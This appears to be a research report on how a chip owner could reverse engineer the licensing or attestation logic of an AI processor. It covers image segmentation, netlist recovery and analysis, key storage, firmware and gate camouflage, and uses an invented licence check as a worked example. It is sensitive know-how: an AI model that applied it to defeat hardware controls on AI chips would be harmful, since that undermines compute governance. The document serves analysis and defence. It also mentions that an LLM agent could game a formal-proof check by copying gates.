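Digital logic is much easier to extract than you would expect from its gate count, because a chip's millions of cells are copies of a few hundred layouts. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) explains that once an analyst has identified a cell, image processing can find the other copies throughout the region of interest.

If a chip uses 500 cell layouts and an engineer needs an hour to identify each one, the job takes 500 hours, or about three months of work, whether the chip has one million cells or 100 million. Identifying a million cells individually, at a minute each, would take more than eight working years. A wrong label on one layout puts the wrong gate in thousands of places, but correcting the label fixes all of them.

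Routing software draws a different path for nearly every connection between cells, so there is no library of wiring patterns as there is of cells. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in the metal layers.

### From outlines to a netlist

Once the outlines are right, tracing is simple. Shapes that touch on the same layer belong to one electrical connection, called a net, and a via joins a wire to the one above it. Software follows these connections from a cell's pin to find the rest of its net. If template matching found the cell, its pin locations are in the library. The netlist then records, for example, a NAND gate with inputs on nets 17 and 42 and an output on net 58.

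Ordinary chip-design tools can do some of this, but they are designed for complete layouts. Harris, Larson and colleagues had to extend such tools in *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts* because layouts drawn from microscope images of the metal contain no transistors or other devices.

### Forty wrong connections

If a chip has a million cells with four connections each, and the software gets one connection in 100,000 wrong, 40 of the four million connections will be wrong. Most of these errors may be in parts of the chip that the analyst does not care about. But if one of them cuts the wire that enables the arithmetic units, the usage meter will appear to control nothing in the recovered design.

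Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, is a poor measure of such errors. At 5 nm per pixel, the narrowest wires and gaps on a 28 nm chip are each about ten pixels wide. A false bridge one pixel thick between two wires mislabels ten pixels, or one in every 27 million in a TechInsights tile, but merges two nets. Software that shaved one pixel off both edges of every wire would mislabel about 10% of all pixels without changing any connections.

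A better measure counts electrically significant differences (ESD) between the recovered wires and a reference. These are opens (broken wires), shorts (separate wires joined together), wires that do not exist, and real wires that the software missed. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports the total as a percentage of the number of metal lines. Its system and U-Net, a common neural network for segmentation, had nearly the same pixel accuracy, at 97.2% and 96.6%, but their ESD error rates were 0.72% and 4.44%. Karadağ and colleagues found, however, that researchers had not widely adopted the measure.

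### Training software on chip images

Most of the recent progress comes from machine learning. A segmentation network learns from microscope images paired with masks that mark the wires. People usually make the masks by hand or by correcting the output of simpler software. In rare cases, the people who labelled the SAMSEM images could not tell whether two lines were connected.

A network trained on one chip often does badly on another because materials, wire shapes and microscope settings differ. The course slides *Lecture 10 IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) say that users must train the model for each new technology. Gehrmann and colleagues wanted a model that would not need this retraining. They started with SAM2, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model, which had an ESD error rate of 75.6% on chip images before any further training. They trained it on labelled images from seven chips and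 tested it on seven others. The 14 chips covered 48 metal layers and feature sizes from about 200 nm down to 20 nm, a range that includes 28 nm.

The comparison below includes SAMIC, an earlier chip-image model based on SAM2's predecessor.

| ESD error rate | Chips used in training | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 0.72% | 5.53% |
| SAMIC | 5.98% | 27.16% |
| U-Net | 4.44% | 44.90% |

Every method did worse on new chips, though poorer images may explain part of this. In the second set, some vias had come off during preparation, and in places polishing had removed the wires and left only their outlines. Training on more chips kept reducing the error rate, with no sign of levelling off. A final model trained on all 14 chips reached an error rate of 0.62%, but this was measured on images from those same chips.

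Part of the SAMSEM training penalised broken and merged wires instead of counting wrong pixels. This reduced the error rate from 0.88% to 0.72% on familiar chips but raised it from 5.21% to 5.53% on new ones. So the large improvement on new chips has other causes. One is that the system examines each image at two scales, using small patches for fine wires and the full picture for large ones.

Processing the images takes a lot of computation. SAMSEM takes 0.92 seconds to process a patch of 512 by 512 pixels on an NVIDIA H100. At 5 nm per pixel, one layer of a 100 mm² die contains about 15 million such patches, which would take one H100 more than five months, or a hundred H100s under two days. For a 5 mm² target, a single H100 would need about eight days per layer. Using coarser pixels on the upper layers would reduce the total.

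### Getting around the shortage of labelled images

Synthetic images are one way to get more training data. Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, used 505 small images of a smart-card chip to train two generators, one to produce new layouts and the other to turn them into realistic microscope images. A U-Net trained on 5,000 of these synthetic layout-image pairs scored 0.918 on real images, compared with 0.904 for one trained on 350 real pairs. The score is the area that both the U-Net and the reference mark as wire, divided by the area that either marks.

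This is a modest gain, and the comparison somewhat favours the synthetic data because the generators had learned from more real images than the network used for comparison. All the images also came from one chip and one microscope set-up, so the result is not evidence about transfer to a new chip. Lee and colleagues left the effect on short circuits for later work, so their scores don't show whether the recovered connections improved.

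Confidentiality makes the shortage worse, because images of a commercial chip reveal its owner's design. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tests a method that lets several laboratories train a shared U-Net without sharing their raw images. A firm that has photographed hundreds of chips for clients could train on its own collection, if its contracts allow it. The results with SAMSEM suggest that training on such a variety of chips would be valuable.

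### Finding and repairing the errors

The best SAMSEM result, 0.62%, is 620 times the error rate in the example of 40 wrong connections. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one connection can run through several metal lines. If 0.62% of the four million connections were wrong, one person would need about ten weeks to correct the 24,800 errors at a minute each. At an error rate of 5.53%, it would take almost two years.

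A smaller target has fewer errors to correct. A block of 5,000 cells has 20,000 connections, of which about 124 would be wrong at the lower error rate and 1,100 at the higher one. Again at a minute each, an engineer could correct the 124 in two hours and the 1,100 in about two and a half days. Finding the errors could take longer than fixing them, so laboratories need a way to locate them.

Some checks use manufacturing rules to flag a via of the wrong size or two wires closer together than the process allows. Others use the logic rule that exactly one output drives each net in ordinary digital circuits, apart from a few shared lines. A short between two signal wires gives the merged net two drivers, and an open leaves part of a net with none. A program can therefore list most isolated opens and shorts without information about what the circuit does, and an engineer can recheck the images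 at those places.

Netlist checks can miss errors that occur together. If a wire breaks and its loose end joins a neighbouring net, each net may still have one driver. The checks also miss a wrongly identified gate if it has the right number of pins, which designers can exploit by using look-alike gates. If an analyst has recovered only part of the die, the checks will also give false alarms at the edges of that part, where wires lead to cells outside it.

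Image quality can also guide the search for errors. SAMSEM marks a patch for manual inspection when its results at both scales are full of speckles. Its errors also cluster. On the new chips, 12 of the 66 images contained at least 46% of them, so photographing those areas on a second specimen could remove many errors at once. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some mistakes may take less work to correct in the netlist than in the images, but they expect manual correction to remain unavoidable.

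### Complete flows

The Barcelona microelectronics institute that developed Gate-X has published a method that runs from delayering a whole chip to writing its layout as a GDSII file. Its software, GDS-X, handles the steps from image acquisition onwards, including joining the tiles, building the stack of layers and using machine learning for segmentation. Other software can then extract the netlist from the GDSII file automatically.

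*Integrated flow for reverse engineering of nanoscale technologies* (2019) addresses chips at 45 nm and below. Its team had both the chip and its original design file, so they could measure how far the recovered layout differed from the original. They describe this as the first quantitative comparison of its kind. From the recovered layout, they extracted the circuit graph of an elliptic-curve encryption block and divided it into smaller blocks. The journal version, *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow for nanoscale* (2020), also covers identifying the elliptic-curve module.

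This is close to what an owner would want from a licensing circuit. Many digital signature schemes use elliptic curves, and a hardwired signature checker would need similar arithmetic. The main difference is that the owner of a licensed chip would have no original layout to check against. Instead of seeing errors immediately in a comparison, the owner would have to find them through rule checks, simulation or a second specimen.

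### How much of this others can repeat

Karadağ and colleagues also tested whether other people could reproduce published results. Of the 187 publications they surveyed, 30 came with artifacts such as software or image sets. Two research assistants tried to run each artifact and reproduce the paper's key results, spending at least six hours on it before concluding that they could not. They succeeded with seven, or 4% of all the publications. The 30 artifacts covered the whole field, including programmable chips and netlist analysis, so the 4% figure is not specific to image processing.

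Every tool they could obtain ran. The failures came from missing material, such as data sets, reference answers or scoring programs. SAMSEM's developers, for example, published the trained models and the code, but for legal reasons could not release the images of 13 of the 14 chips. The other methods may therefore work despite the low number, but outsiders cannot check most of the accuracy figures in this field, and a newcomer could not simply download a working process from the literature.

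The difficulty of repeating academic work is very weak evidence about what commercial laboratories can do. A firm such as TechInsights has its own software, images and staff, and does not need outsiders to be able to repeat its work. Its clients pay for usable circuits, which is some evidence that the process works, though neither the firm nor its clients publish error rates. A state that hired such a firm, or its former engineers, would have much less to rebuild than a new academic group.

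## Finding and understanding the licensing or attestation logic

A firm that completes these steps has a netlist, which for a large chip lists millions of gates without names or block boundaries. The design software also discarded the order of the bits in each stored number. The analyst has to rebuild as much of this information as the question requires.

Karadağ and colleagues divide the work into four steps. In partitioning, analysts group related gates. In module identification, they work out what each group computes, such as an addition. In algorithmic recovery, they determine when and in what order the groups act, and in sensemaking, they relate the resulting procedure to the chip's purpose. Analysts often move back and forth between the early steps, because knowing what one group does makes it easier to see where the next one ends.

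The main public program for this is HAL, which Wallat, Albartus and colleagues released as open source with *Highway to HAL* (2019). It treats the netlist as a graph, with gates as points and wires as arrows between them, so general-purpose graph algorithms can search it. Analysts can also explore the graph on screen and write their own add-ons. A newer description of the program, *HAL* (2025), lists add-ons that search for ciphers, rebuild registers, recognise arithmetic and simulate parts of the circuit.

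### Sorting the gates into groups

Gates within one block usually have many connections to each other and few to the rest of the chip, so clustering software divides the netlist where connections are sparse. Cell positions also help, because related cells tend to sit close together to keep their wires short, and an analyst who started from photographs knows where every cell is. A licensing block may therefore stand out as a patch of densely connected cells on the die.

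The analyst also needs much smaller groups. A 50-bit usage meter consists of 50 flip-flops, each storing one bit, which appear as separate entries in the netlist. Because they have to update together, they normally share control signals, such as the one that permits an update. They also tend to share the sources and destinations of their data. DANA, an algorithm that Albartus and colleagues published in 2020, uses these clues to group flip-flops into registers. It works in repeated rounds because a better grouping of a register's neighbours helps it determine which flip-flops belong to that register.

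DANA's weakness is control logic. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), an analysis of a chip from the iPhone 7, Klix, Albartus and colleagues explain that DANA can mistakenly include a control flip-flop in a data register, which then disrupts the grouping of other registers. They changed the algorithm so it could start from structures they had already identified by other means. This slightly improved the results on most of their test circuits.

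Clustering works less well on optimised designs. Design software merges gates from neighbouring blocks when that makes the circuit smaller or faster, which removes the sparse border between the blocks.

### Working out what a group computes

Software can compare each group of gates with a library of known circuits. It can compare how the gates are arranged, but the same function can be built in many ways, depending on the cell library and the optimisation settings. Comparing what the circuits compute avoids this problem.

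Klix and colleagues do this for arithmetic. Their software looks for a carry chain, the row of gates that passes the carry from one digit to the next in an addition, and collects several versions of the surrounding logic. For each version, it works out which input bits belong to which number and in what order. It finds the order by counting how many output bits each input bit can affect, because the lowest bit of a number can affect every bit of the sum through the carries, while the highest usually affects only one. A solver then checks each version against formulas such as A + B or A − 1. It either proves that the logic matches the formula for every possible input or finds an input for which they differ.

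The team tested this on six open-source designs, each prepared for two makes of programmable chip, and confirmed the function of 94% of the carry chains. However, the identified arithmetic accounted for between 1% and 91% of the logic gates in a design, with an average of 32%. The share was high for signal-processing circuits and low for processor cores, which contain more control logic. These programmable chips have dedicated carry gates that make the chains easy to find. On a chip without them, software has to identify adders from patterns of XOR gates, so the 94% figure may not hold for a chip built from standard cells.

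A block cipher can be recognised from its wiring. It scrambles data by repeating the same round many times. To save area, designers often build the round once and reuse it, so the wires lead from a register through the round logic and back to the same register. The mixing is also unusually thorough. In AES, changing one byte can affect four bytes after one round and all 16 after two. If software follows the wires from one flip-flop in such a register, the set of flip-flops it reaches grows to cover the whole register within a few rounds and then largely stops growing, whereas in ordinary logic the set would tend to keep spreading into other blocks.

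According to Karadağ and colleagues, Leander and colleagues (2024) used the structure of block ciphers to detect cryptographic circuits in netlists. Their paper is one of the survey's seven reproducible papers. HAL now includes an add-on, HAWKEYE, that automatically scans a netlist for symmetric cryptography, which includes block ciphers.

Such a search would not directly find the signature arithmetic in a licence check, which usually has no cipher rounds, but it might find the hash function beside it. A signature scheme normally hashes the message first, and hash functions such as SHA-256 also repeat a round. Klix and colleagues tested their software on a SHA-256 circuit, among other designs. The software started with the bit order of about a quarter of the circuit's multi-bit groups and extended this to at least 97% of them by following the data from group to group. Every order the researchers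 could check was correct.

### Reconstructing the procedure

State machines control when each register and adder acts, which a list of those components does not show. A state machine keeps its current state in a few flip-flops, and logic computes the next state from the current one and the inputs, so the wires form a loop. The gates in the loop belong to a strongly connected component, a set in which every gate can reach every other gate by following the wires forwards. Wallat and colleagues find these sets with Tarjan's algorithm, which is practical for large netlists because its running time grows in proportion to the number of gates and connections.

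HAL can then recover the state graph, a map of which states can follow which. It converts the next-state logic into a compact Boolean form and tries the possible combinations of state and input to find the next state for each. Five state bits and six inputs give 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, combinations, which takes almost no time. Each further bit doubles the number. A 50-bit usage meter also feeds back into itself, so an analyst could mistake it for a state machine. If it had 20 inputs, trying all 2<sup>70</sup> combinations at a billion a second would take about 37,000 years. Counters therefore need the solver instead.

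Searching for loops fails when the loops overlap. In the iPhone chip, Klix and colleagues found 55 strongly connected components. All but seven had at most three gates, and one had more than 5,000, nearly the entire circuit. The data and control logic affected each other, so almost every gate could reach almost every other. Karadağ and colleagues criticise several published methods for assuming that state machines are small and separate, when in real designs everything is often merged into one component.

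Alternatively, the analyst can simulate the netlist with recorded inputs and see which operations take place in each clock cycle. The analyst then doesn't have to work out how the state machines operate, but the simulation covers only the behaviour that those inputs trigger. For example, if the usage meter never reaches zero in the simulation, the analyst won't learn what happens when it does.

No algorithm exists for sensemaking. Karadağ and colleagues describe the step as largely unexplored and found only one proposal for it, manual analysis by experts in whatever the circuit does. An analyst can have a complete and correct description of a procedure and still not know its purpose. For example, a register that counts down to zero could be metering a licence, or it could be a safety timer that restarts the chip when its software hangs.

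### An invented licence check

In this invented example, an analyst has cut a block of 30,000 gates out of a larger netlist, assumed to have no errors. The block contains a signature checker, a 50-bit usage meter, a small controller and a wire that enables the clock of the arithmetic units.

Grouping flip-flops by shared control signals produces a 50-bit register, eight 32-bit registers, several longer ones and nine flip-flops that belong to no group. A solver proves that the 50-bit register can only keep its value, subtract one or add a number from another register, so it is a counter that can be topped up. The eight 32-bit registers sit in a loop of additions and bit rotations beside a table of 64 constants, which match the published SHA-256 standard. Several 256-bit registers feed a multiplier, followed by a circuit that keeps the remainder after division by a fixed prime. If that prime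 appears in a public elliptic-curve standard, the analyst has very probably found signature arithmetic.

The same arithmetic could check signatures or make them. A checker ends by comparing two long numbers and outputs a single bit. A signing engine for attestation would read a private key and output a signature, typically 512 bits long on a 256-bit curve. The analyst would also expect a signing engine's hash engine to take in the firmware and a random number from the outside party. In the invented block, the comparison outputs only one bit, so the block is a checker.

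Five of the nine leftover flip-flops form a loop. Checking their 32 possible states shows that the circuit can reach seven. It tops up the counter in only one of these seven states, which it enters only after a successful comparison. A separate gate tests whether all 50 bits of the counter are zero, and its output leads out of the block to the clock of the arithmetic units.

The register that receives the licence has several fields. One feeds the counter's adder, another is tested for equality with a stored value, and a third is tested for being larger than a stored value. These match three of the checks in Petrie's published design, so the fields are probably the allowance, the device identity and the serial number, respectively. An analyst who had not read Petrie would find them harder to identify. Simulation can confirm the guess, because an owner who runs the chip legally has genuine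 licences to use as inputs. When the simulated circuit processes one, the counter should rise by exactly the allowance in the file.

| Part | What structure shows | What needs simulation or documents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | A hash loop, long-number arithmetic and a one-bit result | Which hash and curve it uses, and what the signed message means |
| Usage meter | A 50-bit register that can subtract one or add a number | What it counts, and in what units |
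| Controller | A loop of flip-flops and the order of its states | When it enters each state in normal use |
| Enable signal | A path from the zero test to a clock | Whether other conditions also stop the clock |

In a real block, the licence would be one of many conditions on the same clock, because chips constantly stop the clocks of idle units to save power. Design software may merge those conditions so that no single wire shows whether the chip is licensed. A chip may also have a signature checker to authenticate its firmware, so finding one would not prove that the chip checks licences. A licence circuit that shared this checker might add little hardware beyond the meter and some control logic. If firmware made the comparisons, the analyst would have to read the program as well as the gates.

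### A vibration controller, recovered in full

The iPhone 7 project is the fullest published recovery of an algorithm from an unfamiliar circuit. Its target was a small field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that loads its circuit design from a file at start-up. This FPGA is named Maggie in Apple's firmware. The researchers worked out from the firmware, patents and leaked circuit-board drawings that Maggie controls the phone's vibration motor, but those sources did not contain the algorithm.

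The configuration file was in the publicly available iPhone firmware, unencrypted, so the researchers didn't have to photograph any silicon. They extended an open-source project's documentation of the file format and used it to convert the file into a netlist of 5,046 gates. Gaps in the documentation left 36 connections missing a source or a destination, which the researchers repaired by hand later, once they understood the surrounding circuitry.

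That netlist was much cleaner than one from microscope images would be. At the best error rate SAMSEM reached, a block of about the same size would have around 124 wrong connections, and some would lead to a plausible but wrong place instead of visibly ending nowhere. Klix and colleagues point out that simulation, which made their project succeed, is sensitive to such errors.

After cleanup, the circuit had 5,496 gates. Software assigned 59% of them to registers, arithmetic and data selectors. The researchers assigned another 24% by hand, including 631 gates of control logic, and left 17% unassigned. They could not untangle the state machines, so they built a small adapter that sat between the chip and the phone's circuit board and recorded the signals on the chip's pins. They then played the recordings into a simulation of the netlist.

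The simulation showed that four units that multiply and add did nearly all the calculations. Over many weeks, the researchers traced by hand where each unit's inputs came from in each clock cycle. They turned the result into equations and then into a Python script, whose outputs they checked against the recordings. They still did not understand what the script was for, but a signal-processing expert, who did not need to know anything about the circuit, recognised filters and a control loop that corrects the motor's movement. The team had also recovered the filters' exact numerical settings.

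The netlist analysis took months, much of it spent writing tools that did not exist, such as the simulator. When the researchers later automated the tracing, they repeated that part of the work on Maggie in days. They then tried the improved tools on another signal-processing circuit, with about 1,000 gates, and finished the whole analysis in only a few days. The tools grouped over 95% of the gates automatically. An expert then drew a diagram of the circuit without knowing what it was, and the diagram largely matched the official documentation. But this test was easier because the circuit was smaller, its netlist came straight from design software, and the designer had supplied inputs for simulating it.

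A licence check would be easier to analyse in one respect, because much of it consists of published standards that an analyst can recognise, whereas Klix and colleagues wanted every number in an unfamiliar algorithm. But its signals would be harder to record. Maggie was a separate chip, so the researchers could record everything that entered and left it, while a licensing block inside an AI processor exchanges most of its signals with other blocks on the same die. The owner would have to simulate some of those blocks too, or work out from documents what signals they send.

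### How people do this work

People still do much of the analysis by hand, so the time it takes depends on their skill as well as on the software. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* assumes that analysts with enough resources will succeed, and treats the time and cost as the unknowns. It draws on research on expertise in other fields. Chess masters, for instance, quickly take in complicated positions and pick out promising moves. A problem also becomes a routine task once somebody can reproduce the solution.

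If netlists are similar, a team should be able to analyse its second licensing circuit much faster than its first. Klix and colleagues spent only a few days on their second circuit, which fits this prediction, but their better tools probably account for much of the difference. A state that expects to meet several such circuits could also train people on published designs before it has a chip to analyse.

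There is little direct evidence about how analysts work. *Towards Cognitive Obfuscation* (2019) proposes designing circuits to exploit the limits of human understanding. It identifies state machines and ciphers as attractive targets for reverse engineers, and a licence check would contain a state machine and related cryptography. *I see an IC* (Walendy, Weber and colleagues, 2024) develops methods for studying how analysts solve problems, and still calls the subject underexplored. There is no established figure for how many gates a skilled person can understand in a day, so estimates of the human work rest mostly on individual projects like Maggie.

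### Language models

Several groups are now using language models to turn netlists back into the code that designers use to describe circuits. *RTLREX* (2026) aims to recover the designers' level of description exactly, and it cites two earlier tools, ReBERT and Gate-Breaker. Karadağ and colleagues also list a 2025 method that uses an older type of language model, similar to Google's BERT, to group single bits into multi-bit words.

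Giving a model the whole netlist at once works badly. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), only 7 of 152 replies to such requests succeeded, and larger models also failed on some small controllers. The paper's system, LOCA, cuts the netlist into cones, each containing the logic that determines one signal. Agents based on a small, cheap model rewrite the cones in parallel. For each rewrite, a formal tool then either proves that it behaves identically to the original gates or returns an input on which the two differ.

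LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs. It recovered the circuit in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 for the whole-netlist approach. An agent could pass the proof by copying the gates one by one, so the paper also measures how much the new description compresses the netlist.

The proof catches the agent's mistakes but not errors in the netlist. If the imaging software connected a wire to the wrong place, the agent will produce a readable description of the wrong circuit, and the proof will still succeed. LOCA could therefore save an owner a lot of reading without making the netlist more reliable.

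*HWRE-Bench* (2026) is a set of tests for language-model agents that covers more of the process. In one kind of task, the agent extracts a netlist from a chip layout. One circuit has 2,072 standard cells, and all its connection names are replaced with numbers. In another kind, the agent repairs a faulty netlist, which is closer to an owner's problem, but the agent also gets a specification to compare it with. Also, the layouts are design data, so they lack the noise, dust and missing vias of microscope images.

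Most evidence on netlist analysis has this limitation, whether or not the method uses a language model. According to Karadağ and colleagues, almost all published algorithms assume an error-free netlist. Maggie's netlist had a few gaps, but it came from a file rather than from images of a chip. The elliptic-curve project worked from real images, but its team could check their work against the original design. Strong results on clean netlists are good evidence that the algorithms work, but weaker evidence of what an owner could do with microscope images.

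### Where the errors would matter

Netlist errors would do less harm in some parts of a licence check than in others. If one wire in the 50-bit counter is wrong, the solver can no longer prove that the circuit subtracts one. But it can return an input that gives a wrong answer, and since the other 49 bits follow a regular pattern, the analyst can probably see which wire to recheck. The hash function is even easier to test, because the standard defines the correct output for any input. If a simulation gives a different output, there is an error somewhere, and comparing the intermediate values round by round narrows down its location.

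The controller can't be checked this way. Nobody outside the design team knows exactly which states it should have or when it should move between them, so an error may produce a different state machine that looks just as reasonable. The controller is also where design software is most likely to have merged the licence check with other functions, and where Klix and colleagues had to do most of the sorting by hand. The analyst might have to photograph the controller on a second specimen, or compare the simulation with the behaviour of a working chip.

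This favours an owner with a modest goal. The hash engine and the long-number arithmetic probably make up most of the gates in a hardwired licence check, and an analyst can recognise both with public standards and existing software. The remaining control logic could be only a few hundred gates. The analyst can use published designs such as Petrie's to guess what those gates should do, and testing a specific guess is easier than starting from nothing. A team that already had its tools and a fairly accurate netlist seems more likely to need weeks or months of analysis than years, though this estimate relies heavily on the experience with Maggie.

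The estimate would be less favourable if the design team had spread the licence check across the chip, or if the netlist had thousands of errors in the relevant area. The search could also take longer than expected. Maggie had about 5,000 gates in total, while an AI chip has millions, and someone has to find the right few thousand before the detailed work can begin. The cryptography is a good place to start because few other circuits resemble it, and the control logic that uses its result has to connect to it.

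## Keys, firmware and disguised gates

Even a netlist with no wrong connections omits part of what a licensing or attestation circuit depends on. It may show that a 256-bit register feeds the signature arithmetic, but not which number the register holds or which program put it there. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, therefore treats information on an individual device, such as its keys, as a different target from the design. A designer can also make the netlist itself misleading by including gates that look like other gates or do nothing.

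### Where a chip keeps its data

Mask ROM, the read-only memory that is part of the shared layout, stores each bit as the presence or absence of a contact or a piece of wire, so photographs of the layers show the data. Torrance and James read these memories with the same techniques they used for the rest of a circuit.

A fuse is a thin strip of metal or polysilicon that a programming voltage permanently breaks. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) compares several memories that could hold a key and notes that a broken fuse looks different from an intact one under an electron microscope. If each licence in Petrie's design used up one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last just over three years at the allowance he gives as an example.

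Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage turns it into a conductor. It can be an ordinary transistor or a via between two wires. Rahman and colleagues say that images taken from above hardly show whether the manufacturer has set a via antifuse.

Flash memory and the older EEPROM store each bit as electric charge trapped on an isolated piece of the transistor. The layout shows where the cells are but not which ones are charged, and an electron beam can disturb or erase the charge. Some products keep a key in static memory powered by a small battery so that a tamper sensor can wipe it, but Rahman and colleagues warn that traces can remain afterward.

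A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. Its circuit measures tiny differences between components that were meant to be identical, such as whether each of a few thousand memory cells starts as a 0 or a 1 when the power comes on. The chip turns these measurements into a key that is different on every copy of the chip. A netlist shows how the circuit makes the measurements but can't be used to predict the results.

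| Memory | Are the contents in the shared layout? | Can they differ by chip? | Do they survive delayering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | Yes | No | Yes, in the photographs |
| Fuses | No | Yes | Yes, if the analyst photographs that layer intact |
| Antifuses | No | Yes | Often, but they are hard to see |
| Flash and EEPROM | No | Yes | Only if the charge stays undisturbed |
| Static memory, with or without a battery | No | Yes | No |
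| PUF | No | Yes, always | No, because the value comes from a working circuit |

Laboratories have read stored secrets from some chips despite these obstacles, so a designer can't assume that any of these memories is completely secure.

### Why only one of the two keys has to be secret

In elliptic-curve signatures, the regulator's private key is a secret whole number *d*. The public key is a point on the curve, *Q* = *dG*, found by adding together *d* copies of a published starting point *G*. With repeated doubling, computing *Q* from a 256-bit *d* takes only a few hundred additions.

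Nobody knows a similar shortcut for getting from *Q* back to *d*. The best general method for an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or around ten trillion years at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second. A sufficiently large quantum computer would remove this protection. The regulator signs licences with *d*, and the chip checks them with *Q*. The regulator could safely publish *Q*, so an owner who reads it out of the chip learns no secret.

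Replacing the signature with a message authentication code would save area, because the code needs little more than a hash function and one secret number shared by the chip and the regulator. But anyone who can check such a code can also produce it, so an owner who read the number could write licences. If every chip had the same number, reading it from one would unlock them all.

An attestation key has to stay secret because the chip signs with it. Each chip has its own key, so an owner who wanted to impersonate 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys. If each extraction destroyed the chip, the owner would lose 1,000 processors, though other processors could then use the extracted keys to impersonate them. The manufacturer could also remove a key from its records if the same key turned up in two places.

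### What firmware leaves out of the netlist

Because Petrie's design keeps the licensing rules in firmware, the chip's netlist would show only a small processor that can add, compare and jump to another instruction, and perhaps a signature engine. Depending on the firmware, the same circuit could require a new licence every eleven days, every year or never.

The photographs may still reveal some of the program. Chips commonly store the first instructions they run in mask ROM because an attacker can't rewrite it. The rest of the program usually comes from a separate memory chip. Firmware authentication, which the H100 has, stops the owner from changing the program but not from copying and reading it.

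Reading firmware is often easier than reading gates. Torrance and James describe how an analyst who knows the type of processor can use a disassembler to turn machine code into readable instructions, then use other tools to arrange them into something like ordinary source code. They always prefer to run the code and pause it to inspect memory and registers, rather than only read it. If the processor has a private instruction set, the analyst first has to work out what each instruction means, and the netlist is useful for that.

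Encrypted firmware looks like random data until the chip decrypts it. Torrance and James say that an analyst needs both the keys and an understanding of the algorithm to read it. The analyst can get the algorithm from the netlist, but the key is in one of the memories described above. Makers of programmable chips have also encrypted their configuration files for years, but *Hardware Reverse Engineering* reports that researchers' attacks had made it possible to decrypt the files for most series.

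If all chips of a model share a decryption key, an owner who extracts it can read every later update encrypted with that key. If each chip has its own key, the manufacturer has to prepare each update separately for every chip, or at least encrypt a common key for each one. An owner who extracts one chip's key can still read the program and learn the policy, because the program is the same on every chip.

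Updates can also change the policy after the analysis. An owner who already understands the circuit doesn't have to photograph it again and only has to read the new file, ideally by comparing it with the old one. But an update can close a hole the owner spent months finding, provided the firmware ratchet then blocks the old version.

### An encrypted chip, taken apart in full

The case study at the end of Torrance and James's paper shows how the gates and the stored data depend on each other. A client wanted Chipworks to analyse a chip with 12,000 logic gates, some analogue circuits, an EEPROM and encryption hardware, and to produce a complete model that would run in simulation. The chip encrypted its external communication using keys stored in the EEPROM, and most of the EEPROM could not be read directly from outside.

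The team began by recording signals while the chip was still working in its original system. They then photographed the chip and traced the whole circuit twice, comparing the two versions to catch mistakes. By working out how the recovered memory and test circuits functioned, they were eventually able to read the keys and the rest of the memory from a working chip.

With the memory contents added, the simulated chip gave the same outputs as the real one. The team had also noticed a 56-bit register. They watched the signals around it in the simulation and saw keys load from the memory, followed by the steps of DES, a public encryption standard with 56-bit keys. After that, they could work out every command the chip accepted.

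The team needed the netlist to get at the keys, and needed the keys to run the netlist. The match with the real chip also let them check their tracing, which an analyst with only the gates could not do. The case is only moderately good evidence about an AI chip, because it is a commercial laboratory's account of its own success, gives no dates or costs, and involves a chip with fewer gates than a hardwired signature checker might need. Designers have also had many years since to learn from similar cases.

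### Gates that look alike

A designer who expects the chip to be photographed can try to make the photographs ambiguous. *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation* (2019), a survey, gives the standard example of a camouflaged cell that could be either a NAND or a NOR gate when seen from above. Both versions have the same outline and visible contacts, but some contacts are dummies that don't connect to anything, and the gate's function depends on which ones are real.

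Other versions hide the difference in the doping of the silicon. Doping sets a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, so two cells that look identical can behave differently. Covert gates also include transistors that are always on or always off. *Designing with Deception* (2025) explains that a designer can use these transistors to change what a gate does or to give it an input that has no effect. Such an input adds a wire to the netlist that looks like a real connection but carries no information to the gate.

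Camouflage takes away much of the benefit of repeated cells. If one layout can have two functions, the analyst has to work out the function of each copy separately. With 64 such gates, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible circuits, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

*Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) reports an early result in which camouflaging 5% of the gates in a test circuit increased its area by about 60%. *A Novel Interconnect Camouflaging Technique using Transistor Threshold Voltage* (2017) describes a way to disguise the wiring instead, and *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016) describes how doping can disguise AND and OR gates.

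| Disguise | Share disguised | Extra area | Extra delay | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike cells, early design | 5% of gates | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Wiring, by threshold voltage | 5% of wires | 15% | 25% | 14% |
| Wiring, by threshold voltage | 15% of wires | 33% | 44% | 29% |
| AND and OR gates, by threshold voltage | 40% of gates | – | 73% | 31% |

These overheads would rule out camouflage for an AI chip's arithmetic units, but a licence-checking circuit is small. Camouflaging the hypothetical 30,000-gate block from the previous section would increase its area by 60%, equivalent to another 18,000 gates, or 0.18% of a ten-million-gate chip. The extra delay would hardly matter because the circuit checks a signature only every few days.

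It is less clear whether the disguise works. *Designing with Deception* says that an electron microscope doesn't show the state of the altered transistors. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has published a successful reverse engineering of covert gates. But both works use these gates in their own schemes, and few people may have tried to reverse engineer them. Rahman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some imaging methods can detect differences in doping. In that case, an owner could identify the gates without guessing, but would need better images of the disguised area, which would probably require slower scans and more specimens.

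### Testing the candidates on a working chip

Besides the photographs, the owner has a working chip to test. Suppose a gate is either NAND or NOR. If one input is 0 and the other is 1, a NAND gate outputs 1 and a NOR gate outputs 0, so a single test identifies the gate.

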